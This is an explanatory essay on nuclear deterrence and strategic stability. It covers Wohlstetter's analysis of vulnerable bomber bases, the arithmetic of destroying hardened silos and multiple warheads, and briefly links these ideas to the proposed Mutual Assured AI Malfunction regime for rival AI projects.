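# Vulnerable retaliatory forces and the stability of deterrence, from nuclear weapons to AI infrastructure

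## Background: first strikes, second strikes and strategic stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect a worse result from acting than from holding back. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on nuclear weapons for this, each expecting that an attack on the other would bring nuclear retaliation. But these weapons are themselves targets, and if an attacker can destroy most of them before they are launched, the threat of retaliation is no longer credible. Strategists discuss this problem as one of strategic stability. Much of their vocabulary dates from around 1958, when Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, argued that deterrence is not automatic.

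### The basic terms

A state can deter an attack by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate, as when a government announces that it will bomb the cities of any country that bombs its own. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail, as when a government defends its airfields with radar and interceptors so that a raid would achieve little.

In practice states buy some of each. The Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of outside experts whose secret study for President Eisenhower became known as the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, recommended spending on both. Its highest priority was to protect and enlarge the American bomber and missile force, at $19 billion over five years. It recommended another $25 billion, at a somewhat lower priority, for air defences, fallout shelters and a missile defence for cities. The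 panel also connected the two, arguing that as long as American cities were unprotected, both the Soviets and America's allies might doubt that Washington would use its bombers in response to anything short of a direct attack on the United States.

A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, especially one meant to destroy the opponent's weapons before they can be used. An example would be Soviet bombers attacking American airfields while the planes there are still parked. Second-strike capability is the ability to survive such an attack and still retaliate with severe damage, as the United States could if enough of its bombers escaped and reached Soviet targets. The size of a state's peacetime arsenal does not determine whether it has this capability. Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009) collects writings by Albert Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta. In the introduction,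 Robert Zarate credits the couple and their colleagues with bringing the distinction between first-strike and second-strike capability into strategic analysis.

Counterforce is attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems, such as a bomber base in Nebraska, rather than on its cities and industry. Strategists have disagreed about which targets nuclear weapons are for almost as long as the weapons have existed. Michael Gerson traces the disagreement to two books of 1946 in his history of the idea of stability, which opens Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Bernard Brodie took the atomic bomb to be mainly a threat to cities, and concluded that the ability to retaliate in kind would make war pointless. William Borden expected a duel between air bases, arguing that an attacker would not waste surprise on cities it could destroy at leisure once the enemy's air force was gone.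 Later strategists settled on the ability to retaliate, as Brodie had described it, as the remedy for the danger Borden described.

Preemptive and preventive attacks differ in timing. A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent. American war plans of the early 1950s, for example, called for striking Soviet bombers on their bases, given sufficient warning that they were about to take off. A state attacks preventively to remove a threat that it expects to grow later. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented Eisenhower with a study that recommended considering "deliberately precipitating a war with the U.S.S.R in the near future", while the American lead lasted. Eisenhower rejected prevention but told the Joint Chiefs that he was keeping preemption.

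### The situation in 1957 and 1958

For most of the 1950s, the American deterrent consisted of aircraft based at a small number of airfields. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) counted 29 bases in the continental United States for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that would deliver the bombs, with 55 planned for 1962. The same study estimated that a one-megaton bomb would destroy unprotected bombers within a radius of over four nautical miles, so one bomb on target could destroy every aircraft parked at a base. The Air Force acknowledged that some bases held as many as 130 aircraft, according to Colby and Gerson, and 38 of its 45 storage sites for atomic weapons were also on SAC bases.

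Outsiders tended to imagine that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) was much more spread out than it was. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that SAC had at least 400 bases in the NATO countries alone, which would have made a coordinated surprise attack nearly impossible. Wohlstetter (1958) replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Alsop's figure was too high by more than a factor of ten.

Official papers from the period show that American officials worried about a surprise attack even though the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120, so their concern about vulnerability had little to do with being outnumbered. In 1957, American commanders learned that they could expect less warning of an attack. On August 27 TASS, the Soviet news agency, announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead from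 one continent to another. On October 4 a rocket of the same type, the R-7, put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The launch shocked the American public and, according to the Office of the Historian's *Sputnik, 1957*, fed fears that the United States had generally fallen behind in military technology. Intelligence officials were less surprised because, by the CIA's own account, its analysts had reported in June that a satellite launch was imminent and that it pointed to missiles able to reach the United States.

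Missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes. In one of RAND's map exercises, set in 1961, Soviet bombers took the direct routes over the Arctic, and on average more than four hours passed between the first radar contact and the arrival of bombs over SAC's bases. That was enough time to get many planes off the ground, though far fewer would have been ready to fight. The Security Resources Panel, which delivered its report to the National Security Council five weeks after Sputnik, hoped that SAC could reach an alert status of between 7 and 22 minutes in the early 1960s. But it warned that the Soviets might have ICBMs with megaton warheads by 1959, and that SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable" to them under existing programmes.

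The panel thought, in its timetable for the years up to 1959 or early 1960, that a surprise bomber attack by either side in a calm period might almost completely disarm the other's long-range atomic force. Each side could devastate the other, but neither could be sure of striking back after an attack, so the side that moved first might decide the war.

Most people who wrote about nuclear weapons believed that two opposing arsenals cancel each other out simply by existing. J. Robert Oppenheimer expressed this belief by comparing the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other, but only if it died too. Wohlstetter listed Winston Churchill, the British physicist Patrick Blackett, the French writer Raymond Aron, Henry Kissinger, George Kennan and the titular heads of both American parties among those who held this belief. Blackett concluded that if strategic air power had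 abolished global war, the urgent question for the West was how little effort would keep it abolished. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still appeal only to "an insane adventurer".

Rovere's example is persuasive because few governments would accept ten hydrogen bombs on ten cities for any prize, but it assumes that the bombs would arrive. A milder version of the same view survived into the missile age as "minimum deterrence". In February 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine described this as an increasingly popular theory that a Soviet lead in the arms race does not matter so long as the United States can destroy Soviet cities. This version at least makes deterrence depend on an ability, so one can ask whether that ability would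 survive an attack.

### What "strategic stability" means

The word "stability" came into this debate from elementary physics. Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist who did most to develop the idea, recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance and unstable if it collapses. Two arsenals can be equal and still be unstable in this sense, just as two gunfighters with identical pistols each have good reason to draw first.

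People have since used "strategic stability" to mean several different things. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three senses distinguished by Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the talks on the New START arms treaty. In the narrowest sense, strategic stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). In a broader sense, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other at all. In the broadest sense, it describes a region or a world in which states have peaceful and harmonious relations.

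Nuclear specialists usually use "strategic stability" in the narrow sense, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that this sense closely follows a joint Soviet-American statement on future arms talks. Governments use the term more loosely, though Acton finds American documents fairly consistent in using the narrow sense. Russian officials apply it not only to missile defence and the survival of Russia's own weapons but also to NATO's superiority in conventional forces, which falls outside the narrow sense. Many Chinese writers doubt that the concept applies to relations with the United States, arguing that stability presupposes a balance and that the two countries' power is too unequal.

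Acton wants a narrower definition than any of Warner's. He calls a crisis stable when neither government sees fear of an imminent attack by the other as a reason to fire first. Other motives for first use may be just as dangerous, but he would call them something else. He then treats crisis stability and arms race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales, because both concern a state's fear for its weapons. A state with this fear can fire its weapons within minutes or days. It can raise their alert level within hours or days, as the United States did in August 1978, when it dispersed bombers after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. It can move existing weapons over months, and Acton thinks that fear of an American first strike was part of what led Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba in 1962. It can also build more weapons over years.

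Critics have long complained that this theory mistakes the cause of wars. Wohlstetter later joined them. In 1988 he and Stephen Prowse rejected the concept of strategic stability because they thought it assumed that countries attack mainly out of a mistaken belief that the other side might attack. Acton replies that the concept doesn't require this assumption. Wars have political causes, and the narrow concept concerns only whether the weapons themselves add pressure to attack once relations have broken down for whatever reason. That seems right, but it means that a stable balance doesn't guarantee peace, and that an arms race can continue without any instability to drive it. As Acton grants, the Soviet Union kept building weapons long after it had a secure second strike.

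### Which forces count as stabilising

How analysts judge a weapon depends on which definition of stability they use. By the narrow definition, the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear force in a first strike, and so limit the damage from its reply, is about as destabilising as a capability can be, because it gives the enemy a reason to fire early. During the Cold War, its American advocates argued that Moscow would be less inclined to invade Western Europe if it believed the United States could come through a nuclear war relatively unscathed. Deterring an invasion would also remove the risk of it escalating to nuclear war. They accepted a small increase in the chance of a panicked Soviet strike in return for what they expected to be a larger drop in the chance of any war. Someone who defines stability as the absence of armed conflict could therefore call the same capability stabilising.

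Missile defence can also be destabilising, though less obviously, since it looks like plain denial and threatens nobody directly. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, so a rival can reasonably see it as part of a plan to strike first. Submarines were more stabilising because they were hard to find and, until the last years of the Cold War, their missiles were too inaccurate to threaten the other side's strategic weapons. Schelling called a weapon good if it "can only hurt people" and cannot damage the opponent's striking force, and bad if it rewards whoever shoots first. By that standard, a missile that can hit only cities is better than one that can hit silos, an uncomfortable result that follows directly from the narrow definition.

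Opinion has changed even on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side could destroy the other's society after absorbing a first strike. In 1955 a committee under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forecast for Eisenhower that the United States and the Soviet Union would reach this condition in the mid-1960s, and that neither would then gain anything by a surprise attack. The committee called this a period of "instability", "fraught with danger", and urged the government to postpone it as long as possible, because it judged the situation by how long the American advantage would last. Later strategists regarded the lack of any gain from surprise as the hallmark of stability.

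The narrow definition is useful because it makes such disagreements explicit. An analyst who uses it can say that a weapon deters better *and* makes a crisis more dangerous, and then argue about how much added danger the extra deterrence justifies. The definition also helps identify remedies. Weapons that survive an attack, command systems that keep working, better warning and reliable communication between capitals can reduce fear of a first strike. They do little if a weak state plans to use nuclear weapons first because it would lose a conventional war. In that case, the remedy is to reduce the conventional imbalance.

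The question now is whether AI projects that rivals can disable create a comparable balance. The proposed regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on such a balance. Under MAIM, the expectation of sabotage by rivals would deter a state from bidding for AI dominance. Deterrence would therefore rest on the same kind of vulnerability that, in the bomber bases of 1957, seemed to invite attack.

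## Wohlstetter's argument that deterrence is not automatic

Wohlstetter argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" that vulnerable forces can invite attack. RAND issued the paper in November 1958, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959. He thought the United States could build a force able to survive a first strike, but that it would find this difficult in the 1960s. He came to this view through seven years of work that began with the question of where the Air Force should keep its bombers.

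### The bomber-base studies

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, asked Wohlstetter to look into how SAC should base itself overseas. Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician and managed factories, first took this for a routine logistics problem, according to Zarate and Sokolski. SAC's plan for 1956 to 1961 was to move its bombers in a crisis from home bases to about 70 installations abroad. Half of these would be large bases from which the bombers would take off to attack. Congress had already appropriated $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad in the 1952 fiscal year alone.

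Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared possible bases by their distance from Soviet targets, from good entry points into Soviet defences, from sources of supply, and from the airfields that Soviet bombers would use. The plan was risky because bases close to Soviet targets were also close to Soviet bombers. The team recommended keeping the American bombers at home and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling, which was cheaper and safer.

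Wohlstetter later described the work in a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint. The team found that as few as 30 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each would have deadly results against the planned system, when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 bombs, many of them far larger. The team had to brief these results more than 90 times. By late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion, and the final report could call SAC's original plan the "formerly programmed" system.

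Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, concluded that the protection planned or recommended for SAC in the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles. In its next major report, the 1956 study in which RAND counted SAC's home bases, the team recommended 50 interdependent measures to give the bombers more warning, help more of them escape and help SAC recover after an attack. The team also argued that matching the Russians plane for plane, the usual yardstick of the time, was irrelevant to deterrence.

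### Striking first and striking second

In an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, Wohlstetter traced deterrence back to Thucydides. He thought the new insight was that an attack aimed specifically at a nuclear force could succeed, and that a force vulnerable to such an attack would invite it.

Most earlier writers had assumed that the bombs would fall on cities. The economist Jacob Viner asked in November 1945 what difference it would make whether country A lost its cities at nine in the morning and country B at noon, or the other way round. It makes very little difference if cities are the only targets, because each side's bombers survive and surprise gains almost nothing. But if the bombers are the targets, those three hours can decide the war, because the country that loses its bombers first has none left to retaliate with.

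Wohlstetter therefore judged second-strike capability by considering attacks on the nuclear force itself rather than on cities. He pointed out that one obsolete bomber with one outdated atomic bomb might destroy a great many supersonic jets and ballistic missiles on the ground. He complained that Washington had responded to Sputnik by trying to match or exceed the Soviet ability to strike first, with more and better bombers, rockets and engineers, and had mistaken this for deterrence.

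He also thought that Western analysts expected the Soviet Union to attack in a way that was convenient for the defender. They assumed Soviet bombers would come over the Arctic in a mass, refuel over Canada and fly through the main American radar line, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. He called such assumptions "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", a phrase that the *Foreign Affairs* version leaves out. A sensible Soviet planner would prefer a smaller raid that gave less warning. The four hours of warning in RAND's map exercise, for instance, depended on Soviet bombers taking the direct routes.

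American air defences reflected the same picture. Wohlstetter told Howard that the Air Defense Command expected raids of 500 to over 1,000 bombers against cities and industry, and that its radar mainly covered the industrial Northeast and the coastal cities. Most SAC bases were in the South and West, where the weather was better for flight training. Soviet officers may have had a similar weakness. Wohlstetter cited reports of Soviet exercises in which usually only the attacking side used atomic weapons.

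Some military writers took comfort in uncertainty, reasoning that nobody would launch a surprise attack without being sure it would work. Wohlstetter replied that the two sides are not equally uncertain. The attacker can study the defender's weaknesses for years and choose the best moment to strike, and a closed society can hide its own forces in the meantime. He recalled that the British air commander in the Far East had told the press on December 3, 1941, four days before Pearl Harbor, that there was "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan".

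### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter broke the task of retaliation into six hurdles. A retaliatory force has to:

1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
5. get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
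6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A force has to clear all six hurdles, so moderate losses at each compound quickly. If each of the five wartime hurdles stopped 20 per cent of the weapons that reached it, only about a third would destroy their targets (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Money spent on one hurdle is also unavailable for the others, so a force that spends very heavily on survival will have fewer weapons with which to overwhelm the enemy's defences.

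Bombers, which would make up most of the American force in the early 1960s, had problems with survival and range. Keeping them ready to take off on warning worked well against Soviet bombers, less well against intercontinental missiles, and badly against missiles fired from submarines close to the coast. Keeping them in the air would solve this, and many people believed that a third of SAC was airborne and ready for combat at all times. But the public record showed that an average bomber flew only 31 of the 732 hours in a month, or about 4 per cent, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Keeping a third of the force in the air permanently would have been extremely expensive and would have increased the risk of accidents. Most of the bombers also lacked the range to attack the Soviet Union without some use of overseas bases. However, a commander could send bombers off on an uncertain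 warning and call them back, which was impossible with missiles.

Polaris missiles were fired from submarines, which were mobile and hidden and so more likely than bombers to survive an attack. The missiles could also reach their targets without overseas bases. But an order to fire had to reach a submarine at sea, and the enemy might already have jammed long-distance radio and destroyed the communication centres. The missile was also small, which left less room for decoys to confuse Soviet defences, and its small payload and poor accuracy made it weak against shelters. Wohlstetter illustrated this last problem with a city of 900,000 people spread over 40 square miles. Five half-megaton weapons, missing by two miles on average, might kill half the population if it had no shelters. With shelters able to withstand 100 pounds per square inch, killing half would take about 60 weapons, and shelters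 deep in rock might push the number above a thousand.

Minuteman, a solid-fuelled land-based missile, could be sheltered, dispersed and kept on alert at the same time. Wohlstetter expected it to do well even against missiles launched from the sea, and it did not depend on radio contact with a moving vessel. But it was small and inaccurate, so, like Polaris, it would have difficulty with enemy defences and shelters. He concluded that no system was clearly better than the others, and that anyone who presented the newest missile as the solution to deterrence was probably considering only one or two of the hurdles.

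### Ten bombers against ten thousand missiles

In Rovere's example, ten American bombers faced ten thousand Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter assumed conditions that favored the bombers, putting each at a separate place in a shelter so strong that it would survive anywhere outside the crater, even inside the fireball. He still estimated each bomber's chance of surviving the attack directed at it as on the order of one in a million.

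He did not print the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that each missile has a probability *p* of destroying its target, and that each one succeeds or fails independently of the others. The bomber survives one missile with probability 1 − *p*, and it survives *n* missiles with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Ten thousand missiles against ten bombers makes 1,000 missiles per bomber. If *p* is the chance that one missile destroys its bomber, counting both breakdowns and misses, then setting (1 − *p*)^1000 equal to one in a million gives a *p* of about 0.014, or 1.4 per cent. At that rate, a bomber would have an even chance of surviving 50 missiles, a one in ten chance of surviving 167, and a one in a million chance of surviving all 1,000.

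Better accuracy greatly reduces the number of weapons an attacker needs. The number needed to destroy a target varies roughly with the square of the typical miss distance, as Wohlstetter noted in his letter to Howard. The 1956 study assumed that Soviet missiles in 1961 would typically miss by two nautical miles at best, but President Eisenhower revealed before then that both sides had reached one mile. Halving the miss distance would allow about 250 missiles to destroy the same targets as 1,000 of the less accurate ones.

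The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that missiles fail independently. Missiles of the same design can share a fault, and a leaked order or a wrong map could spoil many shots at once. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole attack fails for some common reason, each bomber has at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving, however many missiles the attacker adds. That is ten thousand times Wohlstetter's figure, and if the attack did fail this way, all ten bombers would probably survive. A country would be foolish to rely on a 1 per cent chance, but a cautious Soviet planner might well have taken it more seriously than one in a million.

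The few bombers that happened to be in the air would escape the missiles, but they would then have to fly through fully alerted defences. Wohlstetter expected them to do very little damage compared with what Russia had suffered in the past.

### The cost of a squadron and the cost of destroying it

Wohlstetter thought it essential to make the bombers less vulnerable by dispersing them somewhat over more bases, but he argued that the attacker could keep up at much lower cost. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and the equipment to get through Soviet defences, would cost perhaps $500 million over five years. A Soviet intercontinental missile would cost perhaps $16 million, and one might eliminate an unprotected squadron.

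On paper the attacker has an advantage of 31 to one. Wohlstetter reduced this to about ten to one "or better" to allow for missiles that failed or missed. That ratio allows about three missiles, or $48 million, for each squadron. By the formula above, three missiles would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying the squadron if each had a 54 per cent chance.

At the same prices, though, attacking the sheltered bombers in Rovere's example would be ruinously expensive. With *p* at 1.4 per cent, a nine in ten chance of destroying one bomber would take 167 missiles, at a cost of $2.7 billion, and all ten thousand missiles would cost $160 billion. Rovere had supplied the figure of ten thousand, and Wohlstetter accepted it. The cost comparison is therefore an argument against relying on dispersal alone, and only a weak one against keeping bombers or missiles in strong shelters. The prices were also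 uncertain. Wohlstetter reported that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957, and an error of that size in the price of Soviet missiles would have eliminated the attacker's cost advantage.

Pierre Gallois, a French general, argued that strong shelters would let even a small power protect itself. In his example, an attacker would need between 5,000 and 25,000 missiles to destroy the defender's 400 underground launching sites. Wohlstetter thought these numbers far too optimistic for a country in Europe. Soviet missiles fired from nearby would be more than twice as accurate as those fired across an ocean, so destroying a given shelter would take less than a quarter as many.

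### Missiles near the Soviet Union

Thor and Jupiter, the intermediate-range missiles that the United States had arranged to station in NATO countries as its most visible answer to Sputnik, also suffered mainly from being close to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter accepted that the allies needed reassurance, but he doubted that these missiles would survive to retaliate. With the same resources, the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as on bases in the United States, and with much less warning. The press reported no plans for blast-resistant shelters. The missiles burned liquid oxygen, which could not stay in them for long, so they would be slower to respond than bombers on alert. In some cases two governments would have to agree to fire them, and they would need clear evidence to do so because the order could not be reversed.

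The flight time of a ballistic missile is easy to calculate, so the Soviet Union could time its launches to hit Okinawa, Britain and California almost together. Having bases in many countries would therefore not rule out a coordinated Soviet attack, although supporters argued that it would. To survive, bases need to be farther apart than the lethal radius of a bomb, but putting an ocean between them adds little protection.

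A missile that would not survive an attack can still be used in a first strike. Thor and Jupiter were close enough to hit Soviet forces quickly, and Soviet leaders would have had trouble telling what they were for. Wohlstetter thought it would be a mistake to suspect a democracy of planning a first strike, but he expected the missiles to arouse that suspicion, and so "to provoke rather than to deter general war". In a reply published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told a critic that bases abroad were "indispensable" and that he had examined only their role in supporting the strategic deterrent.

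Provocation matters in Wohlstetter's argument because he thought deterrence depends on how a government compares the risk of attacking with the risk of waiting. Waiting could look worse to Soviet leaders who faced a disastrous defeat in a limited war, a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe, or signs of an American attack. The Soviet Union had already recovered from a war that killed more than 20 million of its citizens. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) describes a crisis in which Soviet leaders expected ten million deaths from American retaliation if they struck first, and perhaps 150 million if the United States did. If they considered only expected deaths, attacking would look no worse than waiting once the chance of an American first strike reached one in fifteen.

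### The gun duel

The danger is greatest when both forces are vulnerable. Wohlstetter compared this to "the old-fashioned Western gun duel". Each side can destroy the other's forces and society by firing first, which is also its only reasonable hope of surviving. This is dangerous even if neither side wants a war, because each has to worry that the other is reasoning the same way.

An earlier version of the image dates from September 1944, when a committee of scientists on the American atomic bomb project compared nuclear powers to two men with machine guns in a room 100 feet square. Wohlstetter told Howard that the committee's report also described a war in which each side destroyed the other's cities. The scientists did not notice that the two pictures conflict. Retaliation is impossible in the first and certain in the second, so in neither does a government have any reason to protect its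 weapons. Wohlstetter's argument depends on a third possibility, that a force can survive an attack if its owner works hard enough to protect it.

If both sides protect their retaliatory forces, neither needs to strike first to avoid losing them. A government that knows its force will survive can wait, and Wohlstetter added that it can also take more care against accidental war.

### Why aerial inspection would not be enough

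In 1955 Eisenhower proposed reducing the fear of surprise attack through "open skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air. Wohlstetter, who advised the American delegation at the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, thought the plan badly out of date as a protection against surprise. Photographs could reveal a long, visible mobilisation. But a force that must react within minutes to escape destruction is always nearly ready to attack, so there may be nothing unusual to photograph beforehand. Wohlstetter wrote that no camera can "disclose an intention from 40,000 feet", since a training flight over the North Atlantic looks the same whether or not its crew has orders to continue to Russia.

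Wohlstetter still saw some value in inspection. Aerial photographs could check where each side said its bases were, and agreements might limit how the two air forces operated. But he thought such agreements would be easier to enforce between countries with well-protected forces. If a treaty left each side with a few exposed weapons, a violator could gain an overwhelming advantage by hiding a handful, whereas if both sides had large, protected forces, it would have to hide many more to gain anything.

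### The missile gap and other objections

Many people came to associate Wohlstetter's essay with the "missile gap", the large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that John F. Kennedy warned of before the 1960 election. The gap did not exist, and when Kennedy took office the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles ready to fire.

Wohlstetter had in fact criticised the idea. In a memorandum to Kennedy's campaign, which Zarate and Sokolski also reprint, he argued that comparing the two arsenals before an attack could neither prove nor disprove that the United States had a problem. He also told Howard that his team's 1956 results did not depend on a missile gap, because bombers alone could have destroyed the force planned for 1961. These points answer the charge about his method but don't fully support his forecast. The 1958 essay predicted a vast increase in the attack the Soviet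 Union could deliver with little warning, which came more slowly than he feared.

When John Loosbrock, the editor of an Air Force magazine, reprinted Wohlstetter's essay in February 1959, he told readers that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter had tried to prevent this conclusion about numbers. A larger force may help, but by his reasoning a thousand extra bombers on the same crowded bases would mostly give the enemy more targets.

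Blackett, the physicist whose optimism Wohlstetter had attacked, objected in 1962 that Wohlstetter credited Soviet leaders with a boldness no sane person would have. He doubted that Wohlstetter had ever imagined himself giving the order to attack. The objection is serious because the attack would have been the largest military operation ever attempted without a rehearsal, and a failure affecting many parts of it at once could have led to the destruction of Soviet cities. Wohlstetter replied by drawing on his wife Roberta's study of Pearl Harbor. In 1941 the chief of the Japanese naval staff had compared his country to a patient who would waste away without a dangerous operation. Japan took the risk, although many outsiders would have called it insane. The example shows that governments sometimes gamble when every choice looks bad, but Japan was not risking the loss of all its cities in a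 day.

The simplest objection is that deterrence held, even in the mid-1950s. By Wohlstetter's own later account, neither side then had a second-strike capability, and the Soviet force was even more concentrated than the American one. If two exposed forces really resembled a gun duel, one might have expected one side to attack.

His defenders can reply that his claim was always conditional on how governments designed their forces. Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible", and in the *Foreign Affairs* version he added a passage stressing that it could be achieved. The United States then did much of what he had asked. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official under Kennedy, recalls in Zarate and Sokolski that the new president's first acts included speeding up Polaris and placing Minuteman underground. So the peace of the 1960s is not evidence of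 what would have happened if the weapons had stayed exposed.

This reply works less well for the 1950s, when SAC was exposed. The 1956 study offers a different explanation for those years. It did not consider a Soviet attack imminent, because an attack would depend on whether Soviet leaders knew how vulnerable SAC was and on what alternatives they had. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because RAND's analysts could calculate how many bombers would survive an attack but had no comparable way to calculate how desperate a government would have to be to launch one.

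## How vulnerability creates pressure to strike first

From the late 1950s, strategists tried to model how the vulnerability of weapons affected a government's decision to attack. They calculated how much of an opponent's force a first strike would destroy, then asked how frightened a government would have to be before attacking looked better than waiting.

### The odds of destroying a silo

During the 1960s both superpowers put many of their missiles in silos, underground concrete shafts so strong that a warhead would have to land very close to destroy the missile inside. An attacker's chance of success depends mainly on two distances. One is the lethal radius, the distance within which a warhead's explosion will destroy the silo. It increases with the warhead's power and decreases with the silo's strength. The other is the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within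 which half of the warheads land.

Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the standard formula for the probability that one warhead destroys its target:

*p* = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)^2)

The formula assumes that the warheads scatter around the target in a bell-shaped pattern and that each one destroys everything inside its lethal radius and nothing outside it. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, *p* is 0.5.

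Accuracy matters more than explosive power in destroying a hardened silo. By Washburn's figures, a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of a quarter of a nautical mile has a 49 per cent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch. Doubling the yield would raise this to about 66 per cent, and halving the CEP would raise it to about 93 per cent. In the 1970s some analysts argued from this that the American arsenal, which was smaller but more accurate, was more potent than the Soviet one. Washburn cites a 1974 estimate of 22,000 for the United States and 4,000 for the Soviet Union on a measure that combines yield with accuracy.

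Some weapons also fail before they arrive. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command defines reliability as the probability that a warhead will detonate at its designated point, assuming the enemy does nothing to stop it. The overall chance of success is the formula's result multiplied by this probability. If the more accurate warhead above is 86 per cent reliable, its chance of destroying the silo is 0.93 × 0.86, or about 0.8. Snyder (2024) used such probabilities in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* to study whether non-nuclear weapons could threaten American, Russian and Chinese silos.

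### Why multiple warheads favour the attacker

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a country has 1,000 missiles in 1,000 silos and that its enemy aims two warheads at each silo. If *p* is 0.8 and the warheads succeed or fail independently, each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving, by the same multiplication that applied to Rovere's ten bombers. About 40 silos survive. The attack takes 2,000 warheads however the attacker carries them, but the number of missiles it uses up varies greatly:

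| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 200 | 2,000 |
| Missiles the attacker destroys | 960 | 960 |
| Missiles destroyed for each one fired | 4.8 | 0.48 |

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles carrying ten warheads each. The side that strikes first can fire 200 missiles, aiming two warheads at each enemy silo, and still have 800 missiles and 8,000 warheads afterwards, while its victim has 40 missiles and 400 warheads. If every missile carries only one warhead, the attacker doesn't have enough to aim two at each silo. Firing all 1,000, one per silo, would destroy 800 missiles but leave the attacker with none and its victim with 200. Multiple warheads therefore give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, even when the two forces are equal, which is why arms negotiators later tried to ban them on land-based missiles.

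Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, had earlier used a simplified example to argue that larger equal forces are more stable, because each side would have to build a much bigger lead before it could attack safely. In the example, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. These figures assume one warhead per missile. With ten, the enemy could deliver 2,400 warheads with 240 missiles, less than a third of the number it was attacking.

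A real attack would probably destroy fewer silos than the arithmetic suggests. If both warheads aimed at a silo came from the same missile, one failed launch would spare the silo. Using the 93 and 86 per cent figures above, and assuming that all failures occur in the missile itself, about 144 silos would survive instead of 40. An attacker can avoid this by using warheads from different missiles, but an aiming error common to the whole force is harder to avoid. Washburn describes shots that land close together in the wrong place, so a second shot adds much less than the formula implies. The first explosion can also destroy or deflect later warheads, an effect called fratricide. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of American counterforce weapons, lists both problems as constraints on such an attack, along with the possibility that the victim will launch its own missiles before the warheads arrive.

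### The window of vulnerability

The United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The new Soviet missiles were larger and carried four, six or eight warheads each. As these missiles became more accurate, American analysts worried that they would be able to destroy the roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. By 1980 critics of President Carter, including Ronald Reagan, were calling the years ahead a "window of vulnerability" that would last until the United States built less exposed forces.

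The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) estimated for the Senate how many American land-based missiles a Soviet attack could destroy. The Soviet Union might eventually have 6,000 to 7,000 warheads on its own land-based missiles, but fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables others, would probably limit it to one or two explosions per silo. If Soviet accuracy was no better than 1,200 to 1,500 feet, an attack could probably destroy no more than 40 to 60 per cent of the American missiles. If accuracy improved to about 600 feet, which the office thought possible by the mid-to-late 1980s, two warheads per silo might destroy over 90 per cent. Even then, there was a 5 per cent chance that the attack would destroy only 75 per cent, leaving 250 missiles instead of 100.

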